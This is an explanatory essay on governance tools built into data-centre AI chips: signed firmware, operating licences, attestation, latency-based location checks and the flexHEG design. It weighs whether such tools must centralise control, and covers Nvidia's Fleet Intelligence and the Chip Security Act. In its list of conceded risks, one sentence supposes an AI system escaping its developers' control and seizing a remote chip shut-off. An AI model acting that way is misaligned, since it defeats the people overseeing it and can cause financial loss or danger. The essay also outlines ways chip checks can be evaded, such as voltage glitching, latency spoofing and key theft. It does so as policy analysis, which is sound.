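# Whether Governance Tools Built into AI Chips Must Centralise Control in Governments or Manufacturers

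## How AI chips can report on their use or refuse work

An AI chip is a high-end processor for data centres, where thousands of them work together to train AI models or run them for users. The term does not cover consumer chips such as gaming cards. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in the chip or its firmware (the low-level code that runs the chip) that reports on the chip's use, limits it or makes it depend on permission. Governments are interested in these mechanisms mainly to enforce export controls. Researchers have also proposed using them to check compliance with AI laws and possible future treaties.

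Anyone who can change how a chip reports on its use or refuses work, or who can withhold the permission it needs to run, has some control over other people's computing. Critics expect a government or the chip's manufacturer to hold that control, while designers of shared schemes think several parties could hold it together. Both groups are discussing the same few techniques, most of which are already used in phones and cloud servers.

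### Why rules attach to chips

AI chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, which anyone with access can copy and send abroad in minutes. As O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, chips are physical objects that a supplier can refuse to hand over, and the largest AI developers need large numbers of them, in some cases more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s. High-end AI chips for data centres also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule about them need not affect the rest of the electronics industry.

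Chips can also be counted, at least roughly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a January 2026 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI of the world's stock of AI computing power, with each chip's performance expressed as a multiple of an H100's. The estimate is based on financial reports and analysts' figures, so it counts sales and doesn't track individual devices. Epoch AI also found that ownership is concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together holding 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

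Even fewer firms operate at the start of the supply chain. For AI chips, the "manufacturer" is the company that designs and sells the chip, and Nvidia's chips account for most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. A foundry, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC, fabricates them for Nvidia. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026) put TSMC's share of the world foundry market at 69.9% in 2025, up from 64.4% in 2024. Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) lists shares for the last quarter of 2025 of 70.4% for TSMC, 7.1% for Samsung and 5.2% for China's SMIC.

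Those shares cover contract production of every kind of chip. Fewer companies make the most advanced generations, which AI chips need. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as of 2023. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had devices of the new 2-nanometre generation on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third. In the overall foundry ranking, TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) shows SMIC closing in on Samsung.

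### How a chip checks a signed message

Most of the proposed mechanisms rely on digital signatures, which use a pair of numbers generated together. The holder keeps one number, the signing key, secret and uses it to produce signatures. Anyone may have the other, the public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. Phones use signatures to block software that the maker has not approved; *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the iPhone as its example.

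A firmware update for an AI chip travels as follows.

1. Before the chip leaves the factory, the manufacturer fixes key material in a part of it that nobody can rewrite afterwards. In the H100 the keys are fused into the silicon. The matching signing key stays with the manufacturer.
2. When the manufacturer has a new version of the firmware, it computes a hash of the file. This is a short fingerprint, 256 bits long in a common scheme, and in practice any change to the file gives a different one. The manufacturer signs the hash with the signing key.
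3. The data centre's operator loads the file and the signature onto the chip. The chip computes the hash again for itself and feeds three things into the check: the hash, the signature and the public key. The result is a yes or a no.
4. On a yes, the chip runs the firmware. On a no, it refuses to start.

Engineers call this Secure Boot. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a companion feature, rollback protection, in which the chip keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects older firmware even if its signature is genuine. Without rollback protection, an owner who disliked a new restriction could reinstall an older version without it.

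The chip checks a signature in the same way whether a company, a ministry or a jointly owned body holds the signing key. A designer can also make the chip require several signatures instead of one. The chip does not need an internet connection, because the file can arrive by any channel.

An attacker with physical access to the chip can load altered firmware and then disturb the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks it, so that the check passes when it should fail. Designers respond by having the chip repeat the important steps and compare the results.

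### Operating licences

An operating licence uses the same check, but the signed message contains permission to do a certain amount of work instead of code. O'Gara and colleagues break the technique into three components: the licence, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter might count arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, energy or clock cycles. Clock cycles are comparatively easy to track and hard to falsify.

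The licence contains two numbers that prevent reuse. The first identifies the chip, so the licence does not work on any other. The second is a serial number, which must not be lower than that of the last licence the chip accepted. Designers can choose what happens when a licence expires. One scheme from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, would let an unlicensed chip keep running at 1% of its performance.

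The issuer can shut down a licensed chip without sending a command, by letting its licence run out and not sending a new one. Petrie and Aarne add that a licence can specify the oldest firmware version it will work with, so an operator who wants to keep computing has to install firmware with the newer rules. If licences last three months, the operator can delay an update for about that long.

### Attestation and location verification

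In attestation, the chip signs and an outside party checks the signature, which is the reverse of how updates and licences work. The chip has a secret key, which ideally not even the chip's owner can read, and the party that wants information holds the matching public key. The chip takes a measurement, such as a hash of its loaded firmware or a count of the operations it has performed, and signs it. The recipient checks the signature to confirm that the measurement came from that particular chip and was not altered on the way. The measurement's accuracy still depends on the meter that produced it, because a falsified count can carry a valid signature.

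Google uses a technique of this kind to confirm remotely that attackers have not compromised the chips in its data centres, according to CNAS. The H100 can also attest to its state, but Nvidia built the function for cloud customers who want to protect their data from other users of the same machines. When attestation is used to check compliance with a rule, the possible attacker is the owner, who has physical access to the chip and plenty of time. Ansari cites RAND's finding that the existing features do not guard the processor against physical attack.

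Location verification combines attestation with a measurement of signal delay. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after *t* seconds means that the chip is at most *c* × *t* / 2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A delay of 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometres. Each landmark's measurement gives a circle around that landmark, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. This is precise enough to show that a chip is not in a certain country, but not to find the building it is in.

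Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a nearby chip may answer slowly. In practice, operators of such a system would convert delay into distance using estimates of how the local network behaves. An owner gains little by slowing the replies, because this only makes the circles larger and a regulator can treat a chip it cannot place as suspect. But an owner can exploit the estimates with a private fibre line. Replies then arrive sooner than the estimates assume, and the chip appears closer to the landmark than it is (though never closer than the speed of light allows). The worst case is theft of the secret key, because an owner who extracted it could load it into a second device in a permitted country and let that device answer.

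None of this is expensive by industry standards. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a purely software-based system would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than $1 million over several years.

### What exists in 2026

The mechanisms differ widely in how close they are to use, though writing on the subject tends to describe them all in the same tone. Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, reviewed the literature up to April 2026 and sorted 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a production system or at least a functional prototype. "Near-term" mechanisms still need engineering but no basic research. Those labelled "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built.

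Every entry at the top level works outside the chip: cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring, data centre inspections and export controls. The functions that belong inside the chip begin one level down and fall into four groups.

| Function | Example | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The chip signs a statement of which firmware it is running | In commercial use for cloud security; tamper-resistant counts of computation for a regulator still need research |
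| Locating | Landmark servers time the chip's signed replies | Software methods are near-term in Ansari's rating, and Nvidia has developed a tracking tool for its customers |
| Licensing | The chip slows down when its allowance of work runs out | Intel has sold licences that unlock functions of its processors; schemes that govern AI chips exist on paper |
| Enforcing rules | The chip refuses to join a cluster above a permitted size | Early prototypes of some components, no finished system |

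Designs that exist only on paper can be quite detailed. The engineer James Petrie's design for licensing would spread some 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block would check licences independently and disable a piece of essential circuitry when they lapse. At about 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari doubts that a block this small has room for defences against an attacker who measures its power consumption. Joint control over training runs, in which chips would start work only after several parties had signed, ranks lowest on the scale because it is speculative and has no prototype.

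Changes to hardware are also slow to take effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with new built-in circuitry would displace older ones at the frontier of AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Firmware can reach chips already in data centres much sooner, but it is limited to the physical protection those chips already have.

### The flexHEG design

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), written with co-authors from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, sets out the most developed proposal for enforcing changeable rules. The design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, adds two parts to an AI chip. The first is a guarantee processor, a small second processor that checks the chip's work against a rule set, such as a cap on the computation that may go into one model. It can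 sign a certificate of compliance or block the work, and in the strongest version it sits on the only path for data into or out of the chip. The second part is a secure enclosure around both processors, which either shows traces of tampering or responds to it by wiping the secret keys and permanently disabling the chip. Checks take place locally, so developers need not show their models to an inspector, and the design is open source so that outsiders can look for hidden functions. The guarantee processor accepts a new rule set only if enough parties on an agreed list have signed it. In 2024 the team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, as a starting point for other researchers and without the full security of the design. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that monitors a chip by precisely measuring its power use.

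### Consortium and multi-stakeholder

Somebody has to hold the signing keys for any of these mechanisms, and proposals for joint control use two terms that are easy to confuse. A consortium is a legal and organisational form in which members jointly own or run an organisation under agreed voting rules. "Multi-stakeholder" means that different kinds of parties, such as governments, companies and independent bodies, share in the decisions.

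Suppose Nvidia, AMD and Google founded a company to sign operating licences, with equal shares and one vote each. It would be a consortium, but not a multi-stakeholder one, because all its members design AI chips. If instead the US Department of Commerce signed the licences, but could do so only with the consent of a board of chip companies, universities and foreign governments, the arrangement would be multi-stakeholder because several kinds of parties would share the decision. It would not be a consortium, because those parties would not own or run the department. An organisation would be both if governments, companies and independent institutes joined it as voting members.

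## The argument that such tools must centralise control

Some critics of governance tools in AI chips worry that the tools would centralise control in a government, while others worry about the manufacturer. Different parties can also hold different powers, as when a ministry writes the rules and a company signs the updates. The critics' claim is therefore easier to check separately for each power, by counting how many parties must agree before anyone can use it.

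### When control counts as centralised

Two numbers measure how widely parties share a power: the size of the smallest group that can use it without anyone else's consent, and the size of the smallest blocking group, whose refusal is enough to stop a decision. If a chip accepts an update only when *k* of *n* key-holders have signed it, these sizes are *k* and *n* − *k* + 1. If five of seven must sign, any five key-holders can change the rules and any three can prevent a change.

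Rule changes and operating licences need different signature thresholds, because harm can come from adopting a bad rule or from withholding a licence. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) would require all of a small set of major states to sign a rule change, so that no state could impose one by itself. For licences, they suggest that a signature from any one of those states could keep a chip running, so that shutting it down would require all of them to refuse.

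Control is centralised when one party acting alone can bind or harm the others. The more independent parties it takes to do this, the more control is shared. Three chip companies that each hold a key count as one party if the same government can order all of them to sign. Aarne and Petrie expect something similar if a state divides its votes among separate representatives, since it would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc.

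The table applies this count to a simple arrangement in which one company designs the chips and holds the signing key, and one government has legal power over that company.

| Power | Smallest group that can use it | Smallest group that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | One: the government, or the company where the law leaves it free | One: the government |
| Signing updates | One: the company | One: the company, unless the government orders it to sign |
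| Seeing reports | One: the company, or the government if it demands the data | One: the chip's owner, who can refuse to let the chip report and accept the penalty |
| Granting or withholding licences | One: the issuer | One: the issuer |
| Designing and making the chip | Several: designer, foundry and equipment makers | One: any supplier that nobody can replace |

Making the chip is the only step that needs several parties. Kellerman notes in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. According to Aarne and Petrie, no country has its own complete supply chain for such chips. A government that wants a tool in every AI chip therefore needs either the cooperation of foreign firms or some legal power over them.

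The count does not measure how strong a power is. The only party that can see which country a chip is in has much less control than the only party that can switch the chip off.

### The critics' grounds

Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, a 2024 op-ed in an Oxford journal of international affairs, starts from the legal power the United States already has over chip production. All the most advanced AI chips use American technology at some point in their production. The US government uses this to forbid chip factories anywhere in the world from making AI chips for Chinese designers. It could use the same power to require built-in controls as a condition of export, without asking any other country.

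Vipra expects such controls to spread beyond their original purpose, which is known as function creep. Police forces have introduced facial recognition to find missing children and then used it for mass surveillance. A government able to monitor chips and shut them down could likewise use that power against any computing it found inconvenient, including the ordinary business of companies it did not favour. Manufacturers would also gain power. Software locks on films and music have tied customers to particular suppliers, and temporary licences for chips would let a supplier decide how customers use hardware they have already bought. Vipra argues that in a market as concentrated as AI, this would make it harder for new companies to compete.

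Vipra also argues in the op-ed that if the United States alone imposes the controls, other countries cannot verify that it isn't making unmonitored chips for itself or keeping a hidden way into everyone else's. Vipra thinks they will respond by building their own chips, as China has begun to do, and by investing in open designs that need no foreign licence.

This last point is hard to reconcile with the claim that control must end up in one place. If other countries leave, the United States loses part of the control it wanted, and the world has several separately controlled chip industries. Vipra accepts this and argues that the tools would then fail at their purpose while governments and companies kept their new power over whoever still used the chips. Leaving is also slow. Kellerman cites estimates that the European Union, which wants a 20% share of world chip production by 2030, is on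 course for 11.7%. Vipra concludes that hardware controls "can entrench" the power of governments and corporations, but does not claim that they must.

Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai comes closer to arguing that centralisation is unavoidable. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is mainly about legal permits for developing AI models, which he calls "a potent centralization force". He argues that new companies would have to ask permission before they could match the leaders, that established companies would try to influence the board that granted it, and that this board might become the most powerful group in the world. A few weeks earlier, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

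Howard discusses a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit to build monitoring into chips. He argues that a voluntary scheme would fail because anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring would buy from a manufacturer that had left it out. Governments would therefore have to compel every manufacturer to include it. The monitoring would have to cover personal computers as well as data centres, because people can train large models by connecting personal computers over the internet. Shavit had called policing personal computers highly unacceptable on ethical grounds, but Howard thinks control would not work without it.

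The first half of this argument is persuasive, since a single manufacturer outside the scheme could undo it. The second half depends on how well computers scattered across many places can replace a data centre. In February 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues) judged training spread across masses of gaming chips technically infeasible, though it saw nothing that ruled it out in principle. If such training became practical, governments would have to choose between a rule with a large gap and the wide surveillance that Howard fears.

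Adam Thierer, then at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, also worries mainly about surveillance. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argues against a global regulator for computing power, and against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that humanity might need worldwide monitoring to stop catastrophic technologies. He thinks such a system would open the way to repressive controls on communication and movement. He compares it to a plan US defence officials floated in the late 1990s to require a government backdoor in encrypted systems.

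Yet Thierer also doubts that anyone could set up the system. He sees little reason to think that the United Nations or any other body could persuade all countries to let it monitor their research. That reluctance makes a single world authority over chip tools look unlikely, but a jointly run body would face it too. Without a joint body, the tools stay with national governments and the companies under their jurisdiction.

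Kellerman, writing after the Chinese company DeepSeek's success in early 2025, argues that combining location tracking with a way to disable chips remotely would result in an "enormous transfer of power" to the United States. The bill he discusses, the Chip Security Act, would require location verification, so his claim about power depends on the disabling function, which he takes from a separate proposal.

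He draws a comparison with the F-35 fighter jet, which several American allies fly. The US military has no switch to turn the planes off, despite rumours that it does. But the planes need constant maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that pass through the United States, and it could cut these off. Dependence on a supplier can therefore centralise control even without a tool designed to do so. The owner of an AI chip that needs the manufacturer's signed updates is similarly dependent, though less so.

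### Risks that supporters concede

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, favour governing AI through computing power, but they disagree among themselves about which methods are desirable. They set out the dangers at length:

- Reports about computing may reveal personal data or trade secrets, and a central store of such reports would attract spies and thieves.
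- Attackers could take over a remote shut-off function, and so could an AI system that had escaped its developers' control. The result could be large financial losses or danger to people.
- Powerful companies may try to capture the regulator and use the state's authority for their own ends.
- Governments with central control of a vital resource may suppress dissent, entrench existing inequalities and make poor economic decisions.
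- Restrictions on access to computing may slow economic growth, much of which has come from people's freedom to use computers without asking permission.

They conclude that remote enforcement may be justified only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

The technical dangers follow from how the tools work, since a function that can disable chips is a target for anyone who wants them disabled. The argument for the political dangers relies on historical comparison. On the suppression of dissent, for instance, Sastry and colleagues cite an article about censorship in the Soviet bloc. The article is reasonable evidence of what unchecked governments do with central power, but it cannot show how much power a particular chip function would give them. Sastry and colleagues also refer to Howard and Thierer on this point, so their list doesn't independently confirm those two critics' claims.

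Joint control does not automatically remove the political dangers. Sastry and colleagues note that requiring several parties to approve a large training run would stop any one of them from acting alone, but could also give enormous power to every party with a veto, because each could hold up technical progress for its own reasons.

Most of the recommended safeguards use law to restrict whoever holds a power, rather than dividing that power among more parties. A statute could limit what regulators may ask for, courts could review their decisions, and internal inspectors and public reports could expose abuse. Consumer hardware would be exempt. These measures can make a single regulator tolerable in a country with strong courts, but they protect foreign buyers of the chips less, and a government that controls its legislature can repeal them.

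### The argument in five premises

Taken together, these objections supply the parts of an argument that chip tools must centralise control:

1. A tool that constrains chips needs someone to set its rules.
2. Only manufacturers, or governments with power over them, can install it.
3. Whoever installs it keeps final control.
4. That control cannot be reliably divided.
5. Those who hold it will not give it up.

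It is hard to deny that someone must set the rules, since even a tool that only reports requires a decision about what to report. But a group of any size can set them, and a chip's design can fix some rules so that no one can change them later. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip might always allow any computation in a small enough cluster, or permanently allow certain approved uses, whatever the key-holders later decide.

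The claim about installation is nearly right for anything inside the silicon, and the industry's concentration strengthens it. There may be exceptions for parts around the chip. Aarne and Petrie imagine two rival blocs of countries, each designing and building the tamper-resistant enclosures for the chips the other uses. Each bloc would then have a reason to make enclosures that its rival could not open.

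A manufacturer that installs a tool does not necessarily keep control of it. Manufacturers control firmware today because they hold the signing key. They could instead give the chip the public keys of several outside parties, as Aarne and Petrie propose for the guarantee processor in the flexHEG design. The manufacturer would then be unable to produce a valid update by itself.

Two worries remain. The manufacturer still decides which keys go into its next generation of chips, and it may have left a backdoor in the current one. Aarne and Petrie take the second possibility seriously, and mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Whoever installs a tool therefore does not always keep control of it, but a buyer who cannot inspect the chip has good reason to assume that they do.

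The argument that these tools must centralise control depends above all on the premise that control cannot be reliably divided. One workable shared design would refute that premise, but the design would have to run on real chips and withstand cheating by its own members. Aarne and Petrie describe how such a design could fail: one state secretly finds a way around the rules on its own chips, then refuses to sign any change that would free the others from theirs. That state would be the only one not bound by the agreement, and they concede that the mere possibility could keep many important states from joining.

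No complete flexHEG system exists, so supporters do not yet have a counterexample, but critics have not shown that one is impossible. Vipra and Kellerman give reasons to distrust the United States as the sole holder of control, and Howard gives reasons to expect governments to use compulsion. Neither set of reasons rules out a chip that requires several independent signatures.

The remaining premise, that holders will not give up control, is a prediction about behaviour. Howard supports it with the history of leaded petrol, an example he takes from three technology policy scholars. Leaded petrol solved a problem with engines but poisoned people, and it was so profitable that less harmful solutions were not adopted until legislators intervened. The example shows that an entrenched interest can last a long time but can eventually lose. The premise more plausibly supports "usually" than "inevitably",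 which would require it to hold for every government and manufacturer in all circumstances, including those in which sharing control was the only way to sell chips abroad or obtain a treaty.

The critics' case therefore has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that chip tools inevitably centralise control. It assumes that control cannot be divided, so one workable shared design would refute it. The weak version is that chip tools usually centralise control, because a single company or government normally installs the tool and seldom has a reason to share control of it. A workable shared design would not count against this version until somebody who has control adopted it. Testing the weak version requires looking at who controls actual tools and what they stand to gain or lose.

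### Compared with oversight by other means

Aarne and Petrie defend flexHEG by arguing that even a centralised tool might leave people no worse off if their government would otherwise control computing by cruder methods. They expect nothing like flexHEG to come about unless major governments decide that AI may be as powerful and dangerous as nuclear technology. Governments that believed this would probably impose oversight anyway, and the United States already controls and monitors chip exports. Built-in tools could make the oversight less intrusive, because a company could prove one fact about its work without revealing the rest, and more multilateral, because rules could require the signatures of several states.

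Events in 2026 support the first part of this reply. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the US Commerce Department, citing a cybersecurity risk, used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to restrict early access to its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted. Brad Smith of Microsoft complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules". One department could act alone, without a special function in any chip, and affect every country where Anthropic offered the models.

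The same events give less support to the hope that oversight would become multilateral. A chip can be designed to require signatures from several parties, but it works just as well with one, so someone would still have to persuade a government that can already act alone to accept that restraint.

Critics also reply that a ready-made tool makes abuse cheaper. Building a licensing system into millions of chips is expensive, but each use after that costs almost nothing. A government that wants to stop one foreign company from computing can ban new sales to it, but the ban does not switch off the chips the company already has. If those chips need a licence from that government, it can switch them off just by letting the licence lapse.

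Aarne and Petrie concede that flexHEG would provide a "ready-made framework" for some reporting demands, but answer that information technology already makes surveillance easy for a state intent on it. They add that the user of a chip would always know what it was being asked to verify and could refuse, for example if the demand was illegal. This would protect users against secret monitoring, but only weakly against a government that can make an oppressive demand lawful and punish anyone who refuses. They also concede that licences issued by a single government would give it substantially more power over individual users, which it could abuse.

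Whether the reply or the rejoinder is stronger depends on what would have happened without the tool. If a government would have imposed oversight anyway, the tool may well be milder than what it replaces. If cost or difficulty would have held the government back, the tool creates new control. Aarne and Petrie assume that governments will first be convinced of an extreme danger. This is more plausible for a full flexHEG system, which would be expensive and require wide agreement, than for simpler tools. Governments want location verification to catch smugglers, and Nvidia's tracking tool already exists. Tools installed for such modest reasons would be in place if a later government wanted to use them for something else, which is the function creep that Vipra describes.

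## Who controls the tools in use and those before the US Congress

Fleet Intelligence, software that Nvidia offers to owners of its data centre processors, is the closest thing to a chip governance tool in wide use. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as an optional aid for managing equipment, and within a year announced that some foreign customers would have to use it. Meanwhile, Congress came close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require checks that exported advanced AI chips have not ended up in countries such as China. Neither is an attempt to share control, so together they show who ends up with it when nobody tries to divide it.

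### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had demonstrated the tool privately but not released it. An Nvidia official said that customers could install it as an optional software update, and that it would estimate a chip's location from delays in the chip's communication with Nvidia-run servers. In its public statement, Nvidia described a service for monitoring the "health and inventory" of a company's processors. According to the news site Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

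The general release followed in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains how the released version works. An agent, a small program on the customer's server, collects operating data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent only reads data, so it cannot change what a chip does. Its code is open, so customers can check what leaves their machines, but they have to trust Nvidia about what happens to the data afterwards. On the two newest generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the tool also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. It lacks this check on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so a report about an H100 depends more on the honesty of whoever runs the server.

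Software like this detects smuggling mostly through missing reports. A smuggler who moves a processor to China has no reason to keep the agent running, so Nvidia would notice only that the chip had stopped reporting. It would notice even that only if the chip had been enrolled, and a customer who plans to resell chips illegally will not enrol them voluntarily. To work against smuggling, the tool therefore needs some form of compulsory enrolment.

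Nvidia introduced the requirement in two steps. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region now had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, which get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. The tool was still voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

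On 30 November Nvidia went further, announcing that "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they have and where, so that the US Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia said the aim was to "combat smuggling and diversion", according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 processors, about as many as one leading AI developer may own, so most Nvidia chips were still outside the system.

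No law required any of this at the time, but Nvidia wrote the rule largely to satisfy the US government. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the announcement came a day before the company's chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress about chips that had reached China. The data is also meant for government audits.

Nvidia has not said when the duty begins or exactly how audits will establish a chip's location, according to TecnoAndroid. It has not announced penalties either, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. It may not need any, because it can stop selling to a customer who refuses. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET,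 mentions reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If those reports are right, Nvidia can cut off new supplies to four countries by instructing its partners, without using any function inside the chip.

A Chinese company can rent computing power in a data centre abroad without importing any chips, so a chip's location does not show who is using it. The Commerce Department introduced rules on such remote access on 19 November, and Nvidia said it would apply them worldwide. A neocloud in Europe or Asia may therefore be subject to American rules through its supplier.

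Within a year, a tool for managing equipment had become a tool for enforcing one government's export rules. This is a modest case of the function creep that Vipra warned about, though not a surprising one, because TRT World's sources had described the software from the start as a way to prevent smuggling. The tool's technical power over a chip has not grown. It could only report in December 2025, and that was still true a year later.

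### What the Chip Security Act would require

Smugglers usually work through third countries. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. By one estimate, 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024.

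Congress is trying to expose such transfers through the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs to be confident that they will not reach the Chinese military.

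Its sponsors then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the bill included the measure in November, when the White House had discussed it with lawmakers but not endorsed it. By early December its passage looked likely. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the negotiations, who said that the leaders of both chambers had agreed to include it and that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed approved it on 3 December. Congress still had to release and pass the final package.

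Eastland's sources spoke of only minimal changes during the last negotiations, so an earlier text is a reasonable guide, though the final wording may differ. In June 2026, Huizenga (2026) offered the whole Act as an addition to the House's defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. His text gives the Secretary of Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data centre chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that the Secretary names. Proof that a chip is not in such a country would therefore meet this requirement.

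Exporters could meet the requirement in several ways, if the Secretary accepts them:

- An inspector audits or counts the chips at the buyer's approved site.
- A company periodically confirms that it can account for all the chips. It must be an American company, a subsidiary of one, or another body that the Secretary considers reliable.
- A "trusted landmark server" verifies the chip's location, using software or firmware.
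- Some other method shows with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

The requirements may differ by region and by company, so Commerce could accept a yearly audit from one buyer and demand constant signals from another. Huizenga's text also does not specify who operates the landmark servers. Nvidia runs them in Fleet Intelligence, but the technique does not require this. Transformer describes a demonstration on H100 chips that used servers from Google's cloud service. An independent institute or a foreign government could in principle run such a server if the Secretary trusted it.

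Huizenga's text requires Commerce to consult chip companies, security and privacy specialists, academics and the public before it makes the rules, but gives them no vote, so the process is not multi-stakeholder. Commerce must also allow flexibility where foreign privacy laws demand it. The Secretary can waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too heavily and certain other conditions hold. Congress must receive 30 days' notice of a waiver but has no veto under the Act.

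### Who would receive the data

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say that companies would hold the location data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says in *The Chip Security Act*, its point-by-point defence of the bill, that government agencies would get no live feed and that companies would notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

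Commerce might run the system this way, but the Act would allow the department to go much further. Under Huizenga's text, the Secretary may verify a chip's owner and location in whatever way he thinks appropriate. He may also keep a register of the location and current user of every exported chip the Act covers. To fill it, he may demand information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards, distributes or exports the chips. Cotton (2025), in *Chip Security Act*, had already included the power to keep a register.

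The trigger for reporting has also changed. Cotton's version required exporters to report when they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. Under Huizenga's version, Commerce may require a report whenever the mechanism cannot rule out that a chip has been diverted, after reasonable time for checks and repairs. A long network failure could therefore lead to a report about a customer who had done nothing wrong. The lower threshold makes sense for catching smugglers, whose chips are likely to stop responding, but it would also send the government more data about honest customers.

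In practice, Commerce would rely on manufacturers and cloud companies to do most of the checking, and would have the right to ask for the results. In its cost estimate of the committee's version, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the department to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. A staff that small could keep a register but not inspect data centres around the world.

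None of these duties applies to chips in the United States, and Huizenga's text rules out any reading that would extend them there. That limit is understandable in a law against smuggling, but foreign owners would face checks that American owners would not. To this extent, the bill matches Vipra's worry that the United States would watch everyone's chips except its own.

### Kill switches

Under Huizenga's text, nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. This provision is weaker than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's claim that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

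The clause would prevent anyone from claiming that Congress had told Commerce to require a kill switch, but it would not stop Nvidia from building one. The same list of clauses preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law. The Act does not settle whether those powers already allow Commerce to require a kill switch.

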